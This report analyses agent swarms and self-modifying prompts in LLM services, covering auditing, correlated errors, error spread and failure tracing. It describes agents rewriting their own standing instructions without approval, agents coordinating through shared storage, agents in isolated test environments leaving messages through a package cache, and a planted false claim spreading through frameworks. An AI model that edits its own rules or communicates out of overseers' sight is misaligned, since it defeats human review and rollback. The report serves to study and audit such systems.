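# Agent Swarms and Self-Modifying Prompts as Hazards in Deployed LLM Systems

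## What agent swarms and self-modifying prompts are

An agent swarm is a set of language-model instances that divide work among themselves and influence one another with little central direction. A self-modifying prompt is a set of standing instructions that a running system rewrites for itself, without outside approval of each change. Both appear in services built on large language models (LLMs), which companies now connect to databases, payment systems and other software. A service can have one without the other. This report covers them together because each changes something during operation that engineers usually keep fixed, either the division of work or the instructions that govern it.

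### An agent and its parts

An online kitchen equipment shop might let a language model handle refund requests. According to Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents*, first published in December 2024, customer support suits such systems well because the exchange is already a conversation, and software can fetch the order history and issue the refund.

A customer writes that a kettle arrived with a cracked base. The model only receives and returns text, so the harness, the ordinary software around the model, accesses the shop's database and moves money. The harness gives the model an input made up of the customer's message, a list of available tools (look up an order, read the courier's record, issue a refund, pass the case to an employee) and the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any task. The shop's system prompt might instruct the model to refund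 damaged goods within 30 days of delivery, to request a photograph, and to pass anything above 200 euros to an employee. The model first outputs a request, in a set format, to look up the order. The harness runs the lookup, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. In later calls, the model outputs a request for the courier's record, a message asking the customer for a photograph, and finally a request for a 45-euro refund.

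This cycle makes the system an agent, meaning a language model run in a loop in which it chooses actions, calls tools and reads the results. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?* (2026), describes the loop as two repeating steps, in which a program asks the model for a next action and then carries it out. Anthropic contrasts agents with workflows, where code fixes the path in advance. A refund workflow would always check the order, then the courier's record, then the photograph. An agent may skip the courier's record if the photograph settles the matter, which saves a step but means that nobody can tell from the code which steps it will take. Developers commonly add a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of rounds.

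The context is the text the model receives at one call, and it is the model's only access to what happened earlier in the case. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) write the loop as h(t+1) = h(t) ⊕ (a(t), o(t)), which means that each step adds the latest action and the resulting observation to the end of the history. The history eventually outgrows the model's input limit, and then the harness cuts it or, as Newport describes, works from a summary. Even a lone agent with a fixed system prompt can therefore lose an early detail, such as the fact that the customer has already sent the photograph.

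An instance is one running copy of a model with its own context. On a busy morning the shop might run forty, one per customer. Two kinds of text can remain after a case ends. Persistent memory is text that an agent stores in one session and reads in later ones, such as a note that a certain depot scans its parcels a day late. An instruction file is a text file, often with a name like CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, that the harness loads as standing instructions. Both reach the model as words in its context, so the distinction between a remembered fact and an instruction is partly a convention of the harness.

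An agent's trace is the recorded sequence of its inputs, outputs and tool calls. A release is the exact combination of model version, prompts, tools and harness that the shop tested and approved.

### Several agents, and which groups are swarms

Suppose the shop wants more than one agent on difficult cases, such as a dispute over a 900-euro oven. Kim and colleagues describe any agent system by four components, S = (A, E, C, Ω). A is the set of agents, each with its own model, memory and tools. E is the environment the agents share, in this case the order database, the courier's records and the payment system. C is the communication topology, which specifies which agents can send messages to which others. Ω is the orchestration policy, which determines how the system combines the agents' outputs, whether one agent may overrule another, whether memory carries over between rounds of exchange,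 and when the work ends.

Kim and colleagues then vary C and Ω to get four multi-agent designs. In an independent system, three agents each examine the oven dispute alone and send their findings to an aggregator, which in their version joins the texts without comparing them or taking a vote. A centralized system has an orchestrator, an agent or program that assigns work to other agents and collects their results. The orchestrator might give the photographs to one worker, the courier's record to another and the terms of sale to a third, then read their results and assign more work. The workers have no contact with one another. A decentralized system has no orchestrator. Every agent can message every other, and they exchange arguments over several rounds until they reach a consensus. A hybrid system keeps the orchestrator and adds some direct links between workers.

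Systems whose agents communicate more need more model calls. If each of n agents may take k steps, an independent system needs about n × k calls plus one to join the results. A decentralized system with d rounds of debate needs about d × n × k, and a centralized one with r rounds needs about r × n × k plus r calls by the orchestrator. For three agents, ten steps and three rounds, the independent design needs roughly 30 calls and the others roughly 90, compared with 10 for a single agent. The designs also differ widely in how far they spread errors.

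Decentralized systems are swarms. Independent systems are not, because no agent's work affects another's. Centralized systems are not either, because one orchestrator holds the plan, and an engineer who wants to know why a worker reopened the oven case can look for the reason in one place. A hybrid system is a swarm to the extent that its workers can redirect one another without the orchestrator. This definition rests on a distinction Kim and colleagues make between communication (passing messages) and coordination (directing who does what). The two are separable under an orchestrator, but in a decentralized system a message that reports a finding ("the courier logged the box as damaged") may also change what its receiver does next.

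Engineers build such systems in several ways. *Agentic Architectural Patterns for Building Multi-Agent Systems* (Arsanjani and Bustos, 2026) describes a shared task board. Agents check the board, pick tasks that match their abilities and update the status when they finish, so the next agent can continue. *SemaClaw* (2026), a paper on personal AI agents, describes a simpler design based on handoffs. A triage agent in the refund service would pass a customer to a billing agent by returning that agent as the result of a tool call. After that, the triage agent cannot observe what happens, and there is no coordinator to notice if the case is mishandled. The standard implementation of this pattern is OpenAI's Swarm framework, which OpenAI presented as educational and not as a production system.

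Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms*, use an auction to decide which agent acts. At each turn every agent submits a bid, and the highest bidder acts. Ties are broken at random, and if all agents bid zero, none acts that turn. They trained three agents, a logger, a miner and a smith, to make an iron pickaxe in Minecraft. At one late point in the task, the logger took about 80% of the turns before reinforcement learning and about 45% afterwards, and no engineer set either share.

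Other authors use "swarm" to mean nearly the opposite. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent swarm as a hierarchical system in which a single orchestrator creates subagents during the run and merges their results. *Agent Swarm*, a product from Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, fits that definition, with one orchestrator directing up to 300 subagents that have no predefined roles. Newport similarly describes the swarms in popular coding tools as loops that start other loops, and calls this a strategy for managing prompts.

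These systems are not swarms in the decentralized sense, however many workers they have, because every assignment passes through the orchestrator and appears in its trace. They are still harder to test than a fixed team. In *SwarmBench*, the orchestrator chooses each subagent's role, model, tools and starting context during the task. An organization that approved such a system would be approving the orchestrator's power to create workers, without a list of the workers it would create.

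### Prompts, by who changes them and when

Instructions can change as well as teams, and the ways in which they change run from closely supervised to unsupervised.

| How the prompt changes | Who writes the change | When | In the refund service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited by people | An employee | Between releases | A manager shortens the refund period from 30 days to 14, and the shop tests the new text |
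| Optimized offline, then frozen | A program that scores many wordings on test cases | Before release | The program tries 200 wordings on old cases, and the manager approves the best |
| Fixed, with memory added | People write the prompt, and the agent writes notes | The notes change in service | The prompt stays as it was, and the agent records that a customer prefers email |
| Rewritten in service | The system itself | In service, with no outside approval | After some complaints, the agent deletes the rule about photographs |

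Offline optimization may produce wording that no employee would have thought of, but the prompt then stays fixed, so customers get the same text that the testers did. A prompt's place in this order also depends on how the optimization method is used. Gao, Jin and colleagues also offer a technique called SwarmExp, which extracts skills and tricks from the records of earlier runs and inserts them into the orchestrator's context. If an engineer runs it once before release and approves the output, that is offline optimization, but if the service runs it on live cases every night and loads the output without review, the prompt is self-modifying.

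*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a formal treatment of where self-modification begins. It represents a self-evolving strategy as a function f(Π, τ, r) = Π′, where Π is the current agent system, τ is the record of what the system did, r is the feedback it received and Π′ is the changed system. In this notation, an agent's policy depends on both its model and its context, so a new prompt changes the agent just as a new model does. The survey requires that updates arise from the agent's own experience and have a lasting effect on its behaviour, and that the system have some means of starting the learning itself.

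The survey covers changes to the model, the tools and the architecture as well as to prompts, and it describes a range from "proto-evolution" to "strong self-evolution" rather than a sharp threshold. It also leaves out whether anyone approved the change, which matters most to whoever is responsible for the service. A prompt therefore counts as self-modifying here when a change to it outlasts the task that led to it, works as a standing instruction, and takes effect without approval from anyone outside the system.

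A prompt counts as self-modifying only if the change outlasts the task. Arsanjani and Bustos describe a common technique in which the orchestrator rewords a prompt after a failure, perhaps by adding examples or a stricter output format, and then retries. This becomes self-modification if the harness saves the wording that worked. If the harness discards the new wording after the retry, the next customer gets the approved prompt.

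Memory is harder to classify because an agent can store facts, such as "This customer prefers email", and rules, such as "Customers who mention a lawyer get their refund at once", in the same place and form. Gao, Geng and colleagues list prompt and memory side by side as parts of the context, and the model receives both that way. A note that decides how the agent treats later customers is a standing instruction regardless of where the harness stores it, so a system with a fixed prompt and a memory full of such notes belongs in the table's last row. Plain facts are less of a concern, though they can also affect how safely an agent behaves.

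### Three cases near the line

An orchestrator with two read-only helpers is not a swarm. The refund agent asks one helper to read the courier's records and the other to read past correspondence. Each returns a summary, and only the refund agent can pay. The helpers exchange no messages and can't read anything the other writes, so neither can affect the other's work. A wrong summary can still mislead the refund agent, but only through the visible link between that helper and the agent.

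However, product settings can undo this. In the documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, Anthropic sorts multi-agent set-ups by who coordinates, whether the workers need to talk to each other, and whether they edit the same files. Subagents report back to the conversation that started them, while members of an agent team message one another directly and can share a task list. Anthropic labels agent teams experimental and leaves them off by default. Elsewhere in the documentation, Anthropic notes that subagents can also message each other if the main agent named them when it created them. Someone who approves "an orchestrator with helpers" therefore needs to know whether the helpers can message each other.

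An agent that appends notes to its own instruction file has a self-modifying prompt, even if it never deletes a word. For example, after an angry customer complains about the photograph rule, the agent might add the line "do not ask upset customers for photographs". Every instance that starts afterwards loads that line with the same standing as the shop's own text, along with the old rule it contradicts. If the agent instead puts its proposed changes in a queue and an employee decides whether to merge them, the prompt is not self-modifying, because a person controls the edits. If another agent in the same service approves the changes, the prompt is still self-modifying, because the system is approving its own edits.

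Some multi-agent systems are unplanned, made up of separate agents that happen to share a writable folder. The forty refund instances are independent on the shop's diagram, but they save their working notes to one place. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents in this position stay independent. Each of four agents received a short arithmetic task and access to a shared key-value store, a simple table of names and values, which the prompt presented as part of the agent's own workspace. No prompt mentioned other agents. Two of the four held halves of one problem. In one run, one had to find the digit sum of 861298, which is 34, and the other the digit sum of 659838, which is 39. Both had to report the product, 1326, but neither was given the other's number. Each wrote its half to the store, listed the contents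 again, saw an entry with the name of the missing half, and read it.

With the shared store, both agents in the pair gave the right answer in 49 of 50 runs. In a second version, which another researcher built from a written protocol, they did so in 47 of 50. With a private store and the same interface, the pair succeeded in none of the 50 runs of either version. When the researchers removed the clause "check your workspace again before submitting", OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read another agent's entry in 1 of 50 runs, down from 50 of 50.

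The set-up made coordination easy, because the problem couldn't be solved without the other agent's value and the task text supplied the names under which the agents stored their halves. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often refund instances would rely on one another's notes. Reading another agent's value also doesn't always change the reader's answer. In the same run, an agent with a self-contained task read the value 77, which another agent had left under the same name, rejected it as incorrect and submitted its own answer, 52. But a shared store was clearly enough to serve as a channel. In the notation of Kim and colleagues, every place in the environment E that several agents can both write and read adds links to the topology C, whether or not anyone planned them.

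The forty instances sharing the folder become a swarm once one instance's notes begin to influence another's decisions, regardless of what the shop's diagram shows. Something similar happened at scale in July 2026, when agents in supposedly isolated OpenAI test environments used a shared package cache to leave messages for one another. The episode led Newport to add a correction, because many hundreds of separate loops had been running there rather than a few loops with helpers.

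### What auditing and control require

Suppose the shop discovers that its service paid out 900 euros for the oven, even though the system prompt requires anything above 200 euros to go to an employee. The person handling this needs four abilities.

The shop must be able to reconstruct what ran, which means recovering the model version, prompts, tools, harness and trace as they were at the time of the payment. It must be able to attribute the outcome to a specific agent, step, and sentence or tool result. It should be able to predict behaviour from tests, by running old cases before launch to estimate roughly how often such a payment will occur afterwards. It must also be able to stop the service by halting the instances, or undo a change by rollback, which means returning to an earlier approved state. Rollback restores the service but does not recover the 900 euros.

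Practitioners already sort designs in roughly this way. Arsanjani and Bustos describe the centralized design as predictable and easy to audit, and swarms as hard to debug and govern. Although they include swarms in their catalogue of useful patterns and value them for having no single point of failure, they recommend that companies start with the centralized design. They also report that many production systems mix the two. Their advice is based on experience, not measurement.

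All four abilities depend on a fixed release. Reconstruction needs a version label that refers to one set of texts, which "version 12" does not if the prompt has changed forty times since Monday. To attribute the payment to a sentence, an engineer removes the sentence and reruns the case with everything else held constant, which is impossible if the rest of the system keeps changing. Tests predict the behaviour of the system that was tested. Arsanjani and Bustos recommend sending about 5% of traffic to a new version and comparing it with the stable one, which assumes that neither version changes during the comparison. Rollback needs an approved state to return to. Even with a fixed release, the same model can answer the same customer differently on two occasions, but the shop can measure that variation because the system stays the same. A self-modifying prompt changes the system during the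 measurement. A swarm may leave every prompt and model as the shop approved them, but which agent takes which task and reads whose notes can change with each run, so the tests covered the parts and only some of their possible combinations.

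## How errors spread between cooperating agents

With a fixed release, the shop can measure how often a single refund agent makes a mistake. That rate alone does not predict how often a group of agents will fail, which also depends on how the agents use one another's output and whether they tend to make mistakes on the same cases.

### The arithmetic of many steps

Suppose a disputed refund takes ten steps in a row, each step succeeds 95% of the time, and no later step repairs an earlier mistake. The chance that all ten succeed is only about 60% (0.95¹⁰). This figure is the same whether one agent takes all ten steps or ten agents take one each, so dividing the steps among agents does no harm unless the handovers add mistakes.

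Ten workers can also work in parallel, each on a different part of the case. If each is wrong 5% of the time and nobody checks them, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. This matters whenever the decision depends on every part being right. If an orchestrator reviews each result before using it and catches 80% of the errors, each worker's effective error rate falls to 1%, and the chance that at least one error gets through falls to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. A swarm has no fixed place for a central checker like this, although its members may check one another.

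This calculation treats every error as permanent, but an agent that receives a wrong summary may correct it, ignore it or build on it. It also assumes that workers make mistakes independently, which is not true of copies of the same model.

### Why copies of one model fail together

Two instances of a model can answer independently on repeated runs of one prompt and still tend to fail on the same prompts. *Circuits of LLM Classifiers* (2026) tested eight model-based classifiers on 20 prompts, running each prompt 100 times per classifier. Within a single prompt, the answers of any two classifiers were nearly uncorrelated (between −0.10 and 0.15), because each call draws its answer separately. Across prompts the correlation reached 0.69, because some prompts are hard for all of them. An engineer who reruns one case many times will therefore see what looks like independent noise. The dependence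 only shows up across many different cases, like those a live service handles.

Errors are more strongly correlated between copies of the same model than between different models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured this on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of unknown quantities. The errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, compared with 0.591 for answers from different models. The cause is uncertain. Training on similar text would produce this pattern, and so would questions that mislead all the models. Mistakes in the answer key would too, but removing the suspect questions barely changed the result.

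Suppose three refund agents decide the same case and the majority wins. If each is wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 0.7% of the time. If they always fail on the same cases, the majority is still wrong 5% of the time, and the shop pays for two extra agents without reducing errors. Correlation also makes the 40% figure above too pessimistic, since the errors fall in fewer cases, but a second opinion doesn't help in those cases.

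In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges labelled 1,000 items, and the average correlation between the errors of any two was 0.391. By a standard formula, k / (1 + (k − 1) × r), where k is the number of votes and r is their average correlation, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong together on 51 items. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one.

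Combining models from several companies gives limited protection against errors, since the models tend to make similar ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, whereas the errors of human forecasters in a crowd typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model at 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of questions. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on a web-browsing benchmark. Mixed teams with an orchestrator scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model, while mixed decentralized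 teams gained 2 points, mostly because of their stronger member.

*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) makes the popular engineering argument that systems can get reliability from redundancy and consensus instead of from better individual agents. If errors were independent, five voting agents that are each wrong 5% of the time would produce a wrong majority only about 0.1% of the time. With the correlations measured above, most of that gain disappears.

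A checker's 80% catch rate is also meaningful only if someone measured it with that checker on the errors of the workers it checks. If a checker built on the workers' own model caught 40% instead, an error would get through in about 26% of cases, not 10%. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to expect a lower catch rate from such a checker. Among sources that are wrong equally often, the most harmful to a receiving model is one whose errors match the wrong answer it already favours. A second instance of the same model is close to being such a source.

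### Gains and losses at equal cost

Whether these effects outweigh the benefits of teamwork depends on the task. Kim and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, both as single agents and in the four team designs (independent, centralized, decentralized and hybrid), for a total of 260 configurations. They kept the prompts, tools and total computing budget the same, so the agents in a team had to share the budget that a single agent had to itself. The table shows results for five of the benchmarks.

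| Benchmark | Single agent's success rate | Centralized team | Decentralized team (swarm) | Independent team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +80.8% | +74.5% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | +0.2% | +9.2% | −35% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52.2% | −3.1% | −5.4% | −14.9% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −50.3% | −41.5% | −70.0% |
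| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −1.2% | +5.6% | −11% |

The percentages in the last three columns are relative changes, so +80.8% means that success rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. On PlanCraft, the hybrid team had the smallest loss, −39.1%. Averaged over all benchmarks and designs, the effect of adding agents was −0.3%, but the effect varied enormously.

Kim and colleagues explain the extremes by how well the tasks divide. Financial analysis divides naturally, with one agent covering regulatory news, another company filings and a third operations, while an orchestrator combines their findings. Planning in Minecraft doesn't divide as naturally. To craft a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks and crafted the wall in three turns. The centralized team had one agent look up the recipe, another check an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third craft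 the wall. Two of the three jobs were unnecessary, and the messages about them used up the budget.

The same data suggest that once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, adding agents tends to reduce performance, because there is less room to improve and the coordination overhead remains. This threshold correctly predicted the direction of the result for 94% of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. But on Workbench, swarms improved performance even though a single agent was already above the threshold. On Terminal-Bench, a single agent succeeded 34.4% of the time, so extra agents should have helped, but the centralized team did 19.2% worse. The coefficient behind the 45% figure is also not statistically significant after correction for the number of effects tested.

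In this study, Kim and colleagues report trace-level error amplification of 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralized, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralized ones. People often quote these numbers without saying that they were measured on traces. The factor is estimated from the text that agents produce during a run, so 17.2 does not mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers. Kim and colleagues describe it both as extra work caused by coordination failures and as individual mistakes that reach the output unchecked. The first description fits independent teams badly, since their members do not coordinate.

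Kim and colleagues put error amplification in final answers, the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, at about 1.1 to 1.3. Their average success rates imply 1.18 for independent teams and roughly 1.0 for both centralized and decentralized ones. By that measure, the swarms in this study did no worse than teams with an orchestrator. The trace-level figures support a weaker claim, that swarms make more errors along the way but reach a similar number of right answers.

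Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to predict performance from the properties of the system and the task. It explained about 37% of the variation on held-out configurations (R² = 0.373). A simpler version, using only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reached 0.360, so the detailed measures of coordination added very little. Trace-level error amplification had no significant independent effect. The full version was better at ranking designs than at predicting scores, and it picked the best design for 87% of held-out configurations.

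The study has other limits. Its largest team had nine agents, and stronger models have since replaced all nine models it used. The equal budget is a fair way to isolate the effect of team structure, but companies usually add agents to use more computing power on a task, and the study did not test that.

### Where failed runs go wrong

Success rates do not show what happened inside a failed run, so researchers read traces. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which draws on 1,642 traces from seven multi-agent frameworks and lists 14 kinds of failure in three groups.

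System design issues make up 44.2% of the failures. ChatDev, a framework whose agents play the roles in a software company, was asked for a standard Wordle game, in which players guess a new five-letter word each day. It wrote a program with a fixed word list, and did so again after the researchers explicitly ruled that out. Each message in such a run may be correct, because the fault lies in how the system turns a request into work.

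Misalignment between agents accounts for 32.3% of the failures. In one run, a supervising agent needed to log in to a service through a phone agent. The phone agent had documentation showing the required username format but did not pass it on, and the log-ins kept failing.

The remaining 23.5% are verification failures. A chess program written by ChatDev's agents passed a review that checked things like whether the code compiled, but it still had bugs when it ran because nobody had tested it against the rules of chess.

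Some later papers, including *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026), cite this work for the claim that multi-agent systems fail 41% to 87% of the time "in production". The figures come from research frameworks on test tasks, so they are weak evidence of how often commercial services fail. Some of the 14 kinds of failure can also occur in a single agent, which may repeat a step or ignore its instructions.

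MAST also describes teams with an orchestrator and a shared workspace better than it describes swarms. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) catalogued failures among agents that each keep their own private records. It found no equivalent of three MAST categories (lost conversation history, conversation resets and repeated steps), because these require a shared process. It also found failures that MAST does not cover, such as a team never discovering that one of its members has the ability it needs.

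The closest study of peer discussion is from October 2026. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, ran 7,300 debates on questions from medicine, finance, coding, ethics and other fields, and sorted the 3,211 that ended wrongly after more than one round. Their six categories are:

- reasoning and understanding of the task
- communication
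- consensus and decision
- recovery and correction
- coordination
- use of tools and evidence

A debate can fall into several at once. Failures of recovery appeared in 94.9% of the failed debates and failures of consensus in 83.4%.

The first figure partly reflects how the sample was chosen, since a debate that ends wrongly has by definition failed to recover. The comparison with successful debates is more informative. Pitre and colleagues had a model label errors in 500 successful debates without telling it how they had ended, and 91.2% contained at least one error. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35%. Premature consensus appeared in 20% of successful debates and 71% of failed ones. A wrong framing of the question persisted to the end in 8% of successful debates and 60% of failed ones. So the two kinds of debate began with much the same mistakes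 but differed in how the group handled them.

The second round seems to matter most, because it is when agents first read one another's answers. Reasoning errors fall at that point and consensus errors rise. If most agents were right at the start, the group kept the right answer about nine times in ten. If most were wrong, it recovered only about one time in three. When a minority started out right, the group talked it out of its answer more than twice as often as the minority changed the group's mind. (Why agents give up correct answers under pressure from others is a matter for a later section.)

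Teams of seven agents failed about as often as teams of three, with fewer reasoning errors but more cases in which a correct minority lost. Access to retrieved documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require combining several sources. Teams built on one model failed to recover from errors more often than mixed teams, which fits the correlations described earlier. The agents in these debates ran on open models, some very small, and mostly exchanged arguments, so the percentages may not apply to stronger agents that work through files and tools.

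### How one false claim takes over a group

Pitre and colleagues describe what happens in failed debates, and *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models it mathematically, borrowing from the study of epidemics. The model follows one false claim through a group of agents. An agent has adopted the claim if its output asserts the claim or depends on it, but repeating the claim to reject it does not count. For example, one agent might wrongly report that the courier accepted blame. If a second agent writes "refund approved" because of that report, it has adopted the false claim, even if it never mentions the courier.

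Let s be the probability that a given agent has adopted the claim. From one round to the next, the model updates it as

s(next) = (1 − δ) × s + (1 − s) × f

The first term is the chance that the agent had adopted the claim and still holds it, where δ (delta) is the chance of dropping it through correction or forgetting. The second is the chance that the agent had not adopted the claim but adopts it now. The quantity f is the chance that at least one of the agents whose messages it reads passes the claim on. Each of those agents that has adopted the claim gets one try per round, which succeeds with probability β (beta).

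Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.37 for decentralized groups, meaning that an agent that reads one message containing the claim has a 37% chance of adopting it in that round. If it reads three such messages from three other agents, the chance rises to 1 − 0.63³, or about 75%. All three messages may stem from one mistake, but the agent receives them as separate confirmations.

While few agents have adopted the claim, it spreads if β × ρ > δ. The term ρ (rho) is the spectral radius of the communication network, which measures how strongly its links feed back into one another. In a group of n agents that all read one another, ρ is n − 1. Four refund agents sharing everything would have a ρ of 3 and a β × ρ of 1.11. The estimated δ for decentralized groups was 0.025, so the claim would spread fast. Because δ is a probability and can't exceed 1, no amount of correction after agents adopt the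 claim would be enough to stop it. The group would need members that are less likely to adopt claims, or fewer links between them.

In a one-way chain with no feedback, ρ is zero, so the threshold formula predicts no amplification, yet a false claim can still travel from the first agent to the last. Xie and colleagues describe the threshold as a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

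One study tested how errors spread in six widely used frameworks by planting a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source in the first agent's standing instructions. In chains, the claim advanced one agent at a time. In systems with a central agent, it spread to all the workers once the central agent adopted it. Where every agent could read every other, it reached nearly all of them within three steps. In five of the six frameworks, every agent eventually adopted the claim, including in set-ups with agents assigned to review or quality control.

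In systems with a central orchestrator, a false claim planted with the orchestrator reached every agent in both frameworks tested. A claim planted with a worker reached only 15.9% of agents in one framework and 9.7% in the other, because the orchestrator contained most of the spread. Later corrections also left more work to redo. About 1.0 rounds' worth of work already rested on the false claim when the correction came at step two, compared with 3.9 at step six, though some increase is inevitable because more work has been done by then.

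The planted notice had the authority of the agent's standing instructions, so the result probably exaggerates how easily ordinary mistakes spread. When the researchers inserted a bare false claim as an ordinary message, it rarely reached the final product. When they presented the same kind of claim as company policy, it reached the final product in most runs on five of the six frameworks. A wrong summary from another agent is more like the bare claim, so it would probably spread less often than a wrong line in an instruction file that every agent loads, which is more like the planted notice.

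### Whether better models or more checking would solve it

Models keep improving, and Kim and colleagues found that more capable models did better in every design. But companies use better models for longer jobs. At 99.5% reliability per step, a ten-step chain succeeds 95% of the time, while a 100-step chain succeeds only 61% of the time. Better models also weaken the case for using a team, because a single agent is then more likely to be above the 45% mark.

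Cemri and colleagues conjectured that better models alone would not remove the failures they catalogued, and that the organization of the system would also have to improve. They supported this by redesigning ChatDev without changing its model, which produced gains of 9.4% and 15.6% in task success. Many failures remained, and the models were from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, so the experiment does not show what stronger models would do.

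*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST, a taxonomy of multi-agent failures, to runs by three newer models. Incorrect verification, meaning a check that went wrong, separated failed runs from successful ones more clearly than any other category. It appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini-3-Flash, 83% and 43% with Kimi-K2, and 94% and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B. The rates varied widely between models, but most failed runs contained this error with all three.

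Nechepurenko and Shuvalov tested coordination with a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6. They gave it the same tools and prompt template in five set-ups and had it forecast the outcomes of 100 prediction markets. In the pipeline, where each stage works on the previous stage's output, later stages adopted the confidence of earlier ones without checking it. No two set-ups differed significantly in accuracy after correction for the number of comparisons, but 100 questions are too few to show whether coordination still matters with strong models.

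There is better evidence for adding verification than for using better models, but the measured effect is well below the 80% in the worked example. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, designs in which agents checked one another's work, or an orchestrator checked it, had 22.7% fewer factual errors on average, and 31.4% fewer on financial tasks, where numbers are easy to check. If a checker removed 22.7% of the errors of ten workers who are each wrong 5% of the time, the chance that at least one error got through would fall from 40% to about 33%.

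Stricter checking stops more errors but takes more computation. Xie and colleagues built a filter that sits between the agents, splits each message into single claims, compares them with claims it has already confirmed, and sends contradictory ones back to the agent that wrote them. In tests with planted false claims, the filter kept the claim out of the final product in 89% to 94% of runs on average, depending on how much it verified, compared with 32% when agents reviewed their own messages. The strictest setting used about 58,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) for each usable result, against about 13,000 for self-review. A version that flagged false claims but did not block them protected the final product in only 3% of runs.

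Checking only where errors do the most damage takes less computation, but it requires knowing how errors spread. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran the same question twice, once normally and once with an error added, and had another model score how much each agent's input and output changed. They used these scores to estimate how strongly each agent passes errors on, then combined the estimates along the workflow to predict the effect on the final answer. Across six workflows, their predicted ranking of set-ups by vulnerability had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured effects, compared with 0.47 for a regression that left out the individual agents. Giving retrieved evidence to the one agent the method identified raised accuracy by 19 points on average and used 16% more tokens.

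The same idea can be applied during a task. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) estimates an agent's risk of being wrong partly from whether the agents before it were probably right. Tracking that risk over several steps, rather than only from one agent to the next, improved the predictions by just 0.03 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The gain came in systems where agents work in sequence.

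Yu and colleagues fitted their estimates separately for each fixed workflow and kept the same agents in the same roles for both measurement and testing. The shop could make such estimates for an orchestrator with two helpers, but much less reliably for a swarm, where the route an error takes can change from run to run.

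## Tracing a failure to the agent that caused it

An engineer repairing a system after a failed run has to know which of the agents' actions caused the failure, and even a complete trace is often not enough to identify them.

### Why a complete log is not an explanation

Sentry's *Debugging multi-agent AI* describes how a developer tracked down one such fault. Sentry sells error-monitoring software, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. The developer had built a research system with three agents. Given a question such as whether to rewrite a Python backend in Rust, the Advocate argued in favour, the Skeptic argued against, and the Synthesizer was meant to write a balanced analysis from both briefs. But the analyses kept leaning heavily towards one side.

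The cause turned out to be the Skeptic's web searches. The Advocate got three or four solid data points per search, while the Skeptic used search terms that matched the data badly and got back a single generic result. The Skeptic's brief therefore contained little evidence, and the Synthesizer gave more weight to the better-sourced argument, as a sensible human reader would.

Nothing in this run raised an error. The search returned a result, the Skeptic wrote a plausible brief, and the monitoring software marked every operation "ok". The Synthesizer received only the finished briefs, so it could not detect that one rested on much less evidence. The developer found the fault by reading the tool outputs one by one and comparing what had been sent to the Advocate and the Skeptic, two agents that never exchanged a message.

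A mistake in the log is not necessarily what caused the failure, because successful runs contain mistakes too. In *MASIF*, Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026) had an AI judge mark local errors that did not decide the outcome by themselves, such as a failed tool call or an invented detail, in 1,828 multi-agent traces. These errors appeared in 75.2% of failed runs but also in 54.3% of successful ones. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) concludes more generally that reading a finished transcript cannot separate a cause of failure from something that merely occurred alongside it.

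Reruns are also hard to interpret, because agents often behave differently the second time. Huang and colleagues restored runs to the point of a local error and let them continue without correcting it. On one set of maths problems, 42.1% of the runs that had failed succeeded on the rerun. On a set of general assistant tasks, only 36.7% of the runs that had succeeded did so again.

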